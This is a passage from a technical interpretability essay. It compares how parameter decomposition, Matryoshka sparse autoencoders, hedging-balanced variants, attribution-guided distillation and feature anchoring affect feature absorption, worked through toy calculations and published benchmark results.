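The two parts still add up to $W$, because the two terms containing $u_p v_c^\top$ cancel. On "sun", the merged part outputs nothing and the parent part outputs $u_p$. On "short", $v_p - v_c$ gives $1 - 1 = 0$, so the parent part outputs nothing and the merged part outputs $u_p + u_c$.

| Decomposition | Parts sum to $W$? | Parts needed on "sun" | Parts needed on "short" | Unused parts harmless? |
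|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Yes | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Simple merging | No | 1 | 1 | No |
| Merging with subtraction | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Merging with subtraction therefore meets every requirement of SPD and uses fewer parts. In the toy model from the absorption proof, the average number of important parts is 0.25 with merging and 0.30 without, the same as the earlier L0 figures. SPD's losses favour absorption here for the same reason an SAE's do.

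Real features may make this harder. If the parent's strength varies while the child's stays at 1, the subtraction no longer gives exactly zero. The network may then need the parent part on "short", in which case merging no longer saves anything. An L1 penalty rewards each small step toward absorption, but a part's importance depends on whether the network can do without it, so shrinking its contribution may not help.

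The result also depends on how strict the hierarchy is. When the child appears alone, the decomposition with subtraction uses both parts, while the separate decomposition uses only the child's part. Merging therefore uses fewer parts on average only if the child appears with its parent more often than without it. "Short" meets this condition because it always appears with its parent.

### What the experiments cover

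Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition overcomes feature splitting because it can't add parts freely. Their example is a layer that applies one linear map. A transcoder can describe this map with more and more specific latents, whereas attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) should use a single part, since with extra parts the total would no longer match the layer's weights.

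Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested this idea with SPD. They took Elhage and colleagues' toy network, with five features in two dimensions, and inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged. SPD found five parts for the features and two for the identity matrix, the fewest rank-one parts that can represent that matrix. In a larger version with 40 features and 10 dimensions, it found 10 parts for the identity matrix. APD failed on this model.

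The features in these networks have no parent–child relation, and neither do those in the three main toy models used to test APD. The results are good evidence against unnecessary splitting of a linear map, but they don't test the case where merging uses fewer parts.

The 2026 study moved to a real language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Its method, VPD, adds masks optimised to do as much damage as possible. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the total capacity from half to four times that of their main decomposition, the number of parts in regular use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders used nearly all their latents whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

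This is strong evidence that VPD doesn't split features just because it has spare capacity. But the count can't detect absorption, because the separate decomposition and the one with subtraction both have two parts. VPD's extra penalty on frequently used parts doesn't favour the separate decomposition either. In the toy model, merging reduces the parent part's use from 25% of inputs to 20% and leaves the child part's unchanged.

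A case study of closing brackets gives more direct evidence. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u, v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. At the opening bracket, one weight matrix uses two parts that respond to a wide range of delimiters, including commas, and three that are more specific to angle brackets. Complete absorption would have made the two general parts unnecessary there.

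Removing two other parts, which help identify the closing angle bracket, lowered the bracket's probability to 0.046. The model shifted toward other delimiters, such as a closing parenthesis. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still represented the need to close something. That suggests the model represents this need separately from the type of bracket, and that the decomposition preserves at least some of the separation.

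The study examined only a few prompts and didn't check whether the general parts work on every delimiter. VPD's protection against simple merging is incomplete. The most damaging masks changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25.3 after 160, compared with about 67 when all the weight matrices were removed. Some supposedly unused parts therefore still matter in certain combinations.

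Another obstacle is that decomposing a large model takes vast amounts of computing power, according to Vigouroux and Sharkey in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their alternative finds only the parts that process chosen inputs and puts everything else into one large catch-all part. This could reduce the computing power needed to test for absorption directly. Researchers could decompose a model on spelling prompts, identify the parts that respond to S words in general, and check whether the model still needs them on "short".

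## Does changing the sparsity rule do more than changing the training target?

The published scores suggest that changing the sparsity rule helps more than changing the training target if the new rule forces part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest, as in Matryoshka SAEs. In one comparison on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for a standard SAE. Transcoders showed no consistent gain over SAEs, and end-to-end training made absorption worse in Karvonen's test. But Matryoshka training can also mix child features into the parent latent, so a low absorption score doesn't guarantee that the parent latent represents only the parent feature.

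Changing the sparsity rule alone achieves much less than changing the training target. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE types, including some with L1 penalties, learned thresholds and fixed budgets of active latents. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, beating a type that used the same batch TopK rule without the nesting.

### How a Matryoshka SAE works

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues described the method in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their main dictionaries had 65,536 latents in a fixed order. For each batch of activations, training goes through these steps:

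1. The encoder computes all the latent activations once, and batch TopK keeps the largest ones across the whole dictionary.
2. The decoder reconstructs each activation from the first 2,048 latents alone.
3. It does the same with the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536.
4. Training adds up the five squared errors and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

If $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $M$ is the list of five sizes, the loss is

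$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert a - \hat{a}_m \rVert^2$$

plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing.

A latent in the first group contributes to all five reconstructions, while a latent in the last group contributes only to the final one. The first group has few latents and must cover every input, so it does best with directions that occur often. A latent for "starts with S" is useful there because it helps on many words, whereas a latent for "short" would help on only one.

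Nesting also distinguishes a dictionary with separate latents from one with merged latents. The two still produce the same vector when all their latents contribute, but different vectors when only the first group does.

### The two-feature example

Suppose the first group contains only the S latent and the second group adds the "short" latent. As before, S appears alone on 20% of inputs and with "short" on 5%.

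| Decomposition | First group writes on "short" | First group's squared error on "short" | First group's average error | Full dictionary's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent-plus-child | S | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Merged | Nothing | 2 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the merged dictionary, the S latent doesn't fire on "short", and the latent that fires instead is outside the first group. The first reconstruction therefore misses both directions on that word, and its average error doubles.

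An L1 penalty still pulls the other way. If the penalty applies to each reconstruction, as in the toy experiments by Bussmann and colleagues, the part of the loss that depends on the absorption level $\delta$ is

$$p_{11}\,(\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta)$$

The first term is the extra error in the first group, and the second is the saving in L1 across both reconstructions. The minimum is at $\delta = \lambda$, or at $\delta = 1$ if $\lambda$ is greater than 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the "short" latent absorbs a tenth of the S direction. In a standard SAE, any positive $\lambda$ leads to full absorption. The word's frequency $p_{11}$ multiplies both terms, so the degree of absorption is the same for rare and common words in this model.

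Batch TopK has no penalty to reduce, but its budget of active latents has a similar effect. Merging on "short" lets another latent be active, so it lowers the total error only if that latent removes more error than the merge adds to the first group.

In the artificial 20-feature tree mentioned earlier, the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents stayed active when their children fired, and each latent's decoder direction closely matched a single true feature.

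### Absorption scores and the cost in reconstruction

Bussmann and colleagues then looked at a small language model trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 latents had one latent that fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents learned separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and kept a general latent for female names that still fired on both.

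For a larger test, they trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with SAEBench dictionaries trained on the same data in the same order. The table shows the results for dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Matryoshka | Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

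We expect reconstruction to be somewhat worse, because a separate parent latent is active on every word that starts with its letter, so fewer other latents can be active at a fixed L0. The difference in the network's cross-entropy largely disappeared at higher L0. Training took about 50% longer because of the extra reconstructions.

SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues) found that nested dictionaries, called Matryoshka SAEs, had a 30–40% advantage on absorption and on one test of separating concepts. The advantage was clearest at an L0 between 40 and 200, and above 200 they were often no better than the other types. At an L0 below 100, they ranked fifth of the seven types on reconstruction, measured by how well the network still predicted text.

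These two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because they share authors and baseline dictionaries, and their main evidence comes from one layer of one model. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, the benchmark's concept-based tests showed quite different patterns, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the model representing the concepts less well.

The scores also lack recall figures for the letter latents. A dictionary can score well because it hardly represents the parent, but that seems unlikely here because one latent per letter was enough, and Matryoshka SAEs were better than batch TopK SAEs at detecting other known concepts with a single latent.

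### Which parents does nesting protect?

Nesting protects a parent only if its child comes in a later group. If both are in the same group, every partial reconstruction includes either both latents or neither. Separate and merged latents then give the same error at every stage, so sparsity again favours merging.

With Bussmann and colleagues' group sizes, the last group contains 34,816 latents, just over half the dictionary. A parent too rare to be learned in an earlier group would be in this one with its children, where nesting would not protect it from absorption. First letters are common, so the spelling benchmark probably tests nesting under favorable conditions, whereas a monitor for deception might depend on a much rarer parent.

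Their experiments with the number of groups fit this account. Three groups led to more absorption than five. Ten led to slightly less than five but made reconstruction and automatic explanations considerably worse. Choosing the group boundaries at random for each batch would eventually separate any parent from its child, but it scored about the same as fixed boundaries or slightly worse.

When Bussmann and colleagues gave less weight to the reconstructions from small groups, cross-entropy improved to about the level of a standard SAE, but absorption increased.

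### The objection from feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but make hedging worse. The first group of latents is prone to hedging because it is in effect a very small SAE.

We can see this in the two-feature example. If the first group has one latent and no sparsity penalty, a pure S direction gives an average error of 0.050. Adding 0.24 of the "short" direction for each unit of S lowers the error to 0.038. This matches the direction learned by the one-latent SAE described earlier. The latent reconstructs "short" better but adds a little of the "short" direction to "sun", where it doesn't belong.

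Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that lacked its own latent, that direction should change once the feature gets one. They counted only changes along the new latents' directions and subtracted the amount expected along random directions. In one case, the new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links.

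The first group in the main experiment by Bussmann and colleagues has 2,048 latents. Hedging was worst at 4,096 latents or fewer, so the group's general latents probably contain parts of their children. The absorption score wouldn't show this, because a hedged S latent fires on "short" even more strongly than a clean one would, and the word counts as a success.

### Balancing hedging against absorption

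The full reconstruction limits hedging, because the extra "short" component also causes an error on "sun" when every latent is available. The balance depends on the weight $\beta$ of the first group's loss relative to the full dictionary's. For the two-feature example with $\lambda = 0.1$, separate calculations for the two effects give:

| Weight of the first group's loss | "Short" component in the S latent, per unit of S | Share of S absorbed by the "short" latent |
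|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard SAE) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 (ordinary Matryoshka) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| S latent trained on the first group's loss alone | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The hedging column leaves out the sparsity penalty, and the absorption column assumes that the S latent writes a pure S direction. In a real SAE, hedging adds some of the child's direction to the encoder row and absorption subtracts some from the same row, so the two effects can partly cancel.

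Chanin and colleagues used this cancellation in a balance Matryoshka SAE, which gives each group's loss an adjustable weight. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly, although training started from the correct answer. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight worked for all three. Even at the best weight, the parent latent showed slight absorption on the rarest child and slight hedging on the most common one.

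Chanin and colleagues then trained balance Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with ten random seeds for each setting. Multiplying the weight by 0.75 at each step toward the smallest group gave better results on splitting and single-latent detection than either a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and absorption stayed low. This is good evidence that some hedging is avoidable, but they don't expect the method to remove hedging or absorption completely.

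Bussmann and colleagues don't appear to have answered the objection directly, but in one relevant experiment they stopped the errors of larger reconstructions from influencing earlier groups, as in the table's last row. Absorption fell at low L0, but reconstruction and concept detection got worse, as we'd expect if hedging had increased. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a release post from the group behind the hedging work, gives this tradeoff between hedging and absorption as the reason for letting all the errors influence every group.

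The objection therefore limits the benefit of nesting but does not eliminate it. Ordinary Matryoshka SAEs separated concepts better than the alternatives in SAEBench. They also did best in SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso improved them further, especially at low L0, by training each group's inactive latents on that group's remaining error.

### Adding attributions to nesting

If nesting and attributions address different weaknesses, combining them might work better than either alone. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use attributions to choose a small set of latents, which they call the core, and carry it from one Matryoshka SAE to the next. Each cycle has four steps:

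1. Train a Matryoshka SAE in which the core takes part in every reconstruction.
2. Compute the attribution of each latent in the core and the first group. A latent's score is the 99th percentile of the size of its attribution across tokens.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Copy the encoder rows of these latents into a new SAE and freeze them. Reset everything else to random values, including the core's biases and decoder columns.

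The first core came from an existing SAEBench dictionary. After seven cycles on Gemma 2 2B, Martin-Linares and Ling kept the 197 latents that had survived the last two selections. They froze the encoder rows for those latents in new SAEs, which they trained at six levels of sparsity.

The new SAEs had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others. At the lowest L0 values, their latents became much harder to explain automatically. Martin-Linares and Ling don't say how much absorption improved or report a separate result for splitting.

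The design doesn't separate the effect of attributions from that of nesting, because every new SAE has both. Attributions also never enter the training loss, which remains the Matryoshka reconstruction error. They only determine which encoder rows carry over.

Two other changes could explain the improvement. One is that core latents don't count toward the limit on active latents in the main version, so a parent in the core can stay active without using up any of that limit. Martin-Linares and Ling also tested a version that counts core latents, and the overall trends were similar.

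The other change is freezing, which could reduce absorption regardless of how the latents were chosen. A frozen encoder row keeps any exceptions it already has but can't acquire new ones. We also don't know how many of the 197 latents track first letters, which the network rarely needs on ordinary text.

They did compare their core with one made of random directions. The SAE gradually stopped using the random core but continued to use the selected one. This shows that the selected directions are useful, but not that selecting directions by attribution works better than a simpler rule would.

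A more informative control would be to freeze 197 trained latents chosen by how often they fire, then compare absorption. A second control would be to freeze a core selected by attribution in an SAE without nesting.

### Anchoring known features

Feature anchoring, the remedy that Tang and colleagues proposed, takes a more direct route. For latents 1 to $k$, with encoder rows $e_i$, decoder columns $d_i$ and known target directions $\tilde{e}_i$ and $\tilde{d}_i$, it adds the penalty

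$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( \lVert e_i - \tilde{e}_i \rVert^2 + \lVert d_i - \tilde{d}_i \rVert^2 \right)$$

In the toy model with one parent and one child, anchoring the parent latent with the same weight as the L1 penalty would reduce absorption from 1 to 0.025. Unlike nesting, anchoring doesn't depend on which group a latent belongs to, but it can't help find new parents.

Choosing the target direction is also difficult. For real data, Tang and colleagues average the activations in a labelled class and scale the result to length one. The average for words that start with S would probably contain a lot that is common to all words, so a trained probe's direction might be a better anchor.

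They scored anchoring on 1,000 artificial features and counted only those they hadn't anchored:

| Dictionary | Features recovered | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% |

The gains are modest but consistent, and they extend to features without anchors. The Matryoshka SAE had no advantage over the TopK SAE, which makes sense because the features had no parents or children. For the same reason, the test can't show whether anchoring reduces absorption.

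### The missing experiment

The best evidence on nesting comes from SAEs that reconstruct activations, while studies of other training targets mostly use dictionaries without nesting. A study would have to vary both nesting and the training target to compare their effects fairly.

Some studies come close to answering this. The *Sparse Transformer* experiments included SAEs and transcoders, each with and without nesting, but compared their decoder directions with known neurons instead of measuring absorption. Tang and colleagues tested a Matryoshka SAE and a transcoder, but not a Matryoshka transcoder.

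The Gemma Scope 2 collection contains many of the necessary dictionaries, because McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few of its SAEs and transcoders end to end. We could use these to compare training targets for nested dictionaries, but the collection has no matching set without nesting. The end-to-end dictionaries were also first trained on squared error, so we can't use them to tell what end-to-end training from scratch would produce.

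The missing experiment would train an SAE, an end-to-end SAE and a transcoder, each with and without nesting, for the output of one MLP layer. All six kinds of dictionary would write to the same space, so one probe could test their decoder directions. The layer would have to write first-letter information, or there would be no first-letter feature to absorb. Training each kind at three values of L0 with three random seeds would take 54 dictionaries, about a quarter as many as Karvonen and colleagues trained for SAEBench.

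In the nested versions, each group would have to meet the dictionary's training target. For example, a transcoder's first group would have to predict the MLP's output by itself. Training a nested end-to-end SAE would require running the rest of the network once for each partial reconstruction, so it would need the most compute of the six versions.

The two changes may not simply add up. Suppose that the training target multiplies the cost of errors along the parent's direction by $w$. Without nesting, a strict parent and child have no such errors, so $w$ makes no difference and absorption is complete. With nesting, the first group does make these errors, and absorption settles at $\lambda / w$, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the predictions for $\lambda = 0.1$, with illustrative values of $w$:

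| Training target | $w$ | Absorption without nesting | Absorption with nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Network output, mostly spelling prompts | 4 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Network output, ordinary text | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| MLP output, weak response to the parent | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |

The figures for network output are the least certain, because they rely on a small-error approximation of the output's response, and the first group's errors are large. They still suggest that nesting could make the training target matter. A target that depends on the parent would then help preserve the parent's latent, while one that barely depends on the parent would undo part of the benefit of nesting.

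The study should measure hedging as well as absorption, recall and precision, since a nested dictionary's S latent could fire everywhere it should and still include parts of "short" in its decoder direction.
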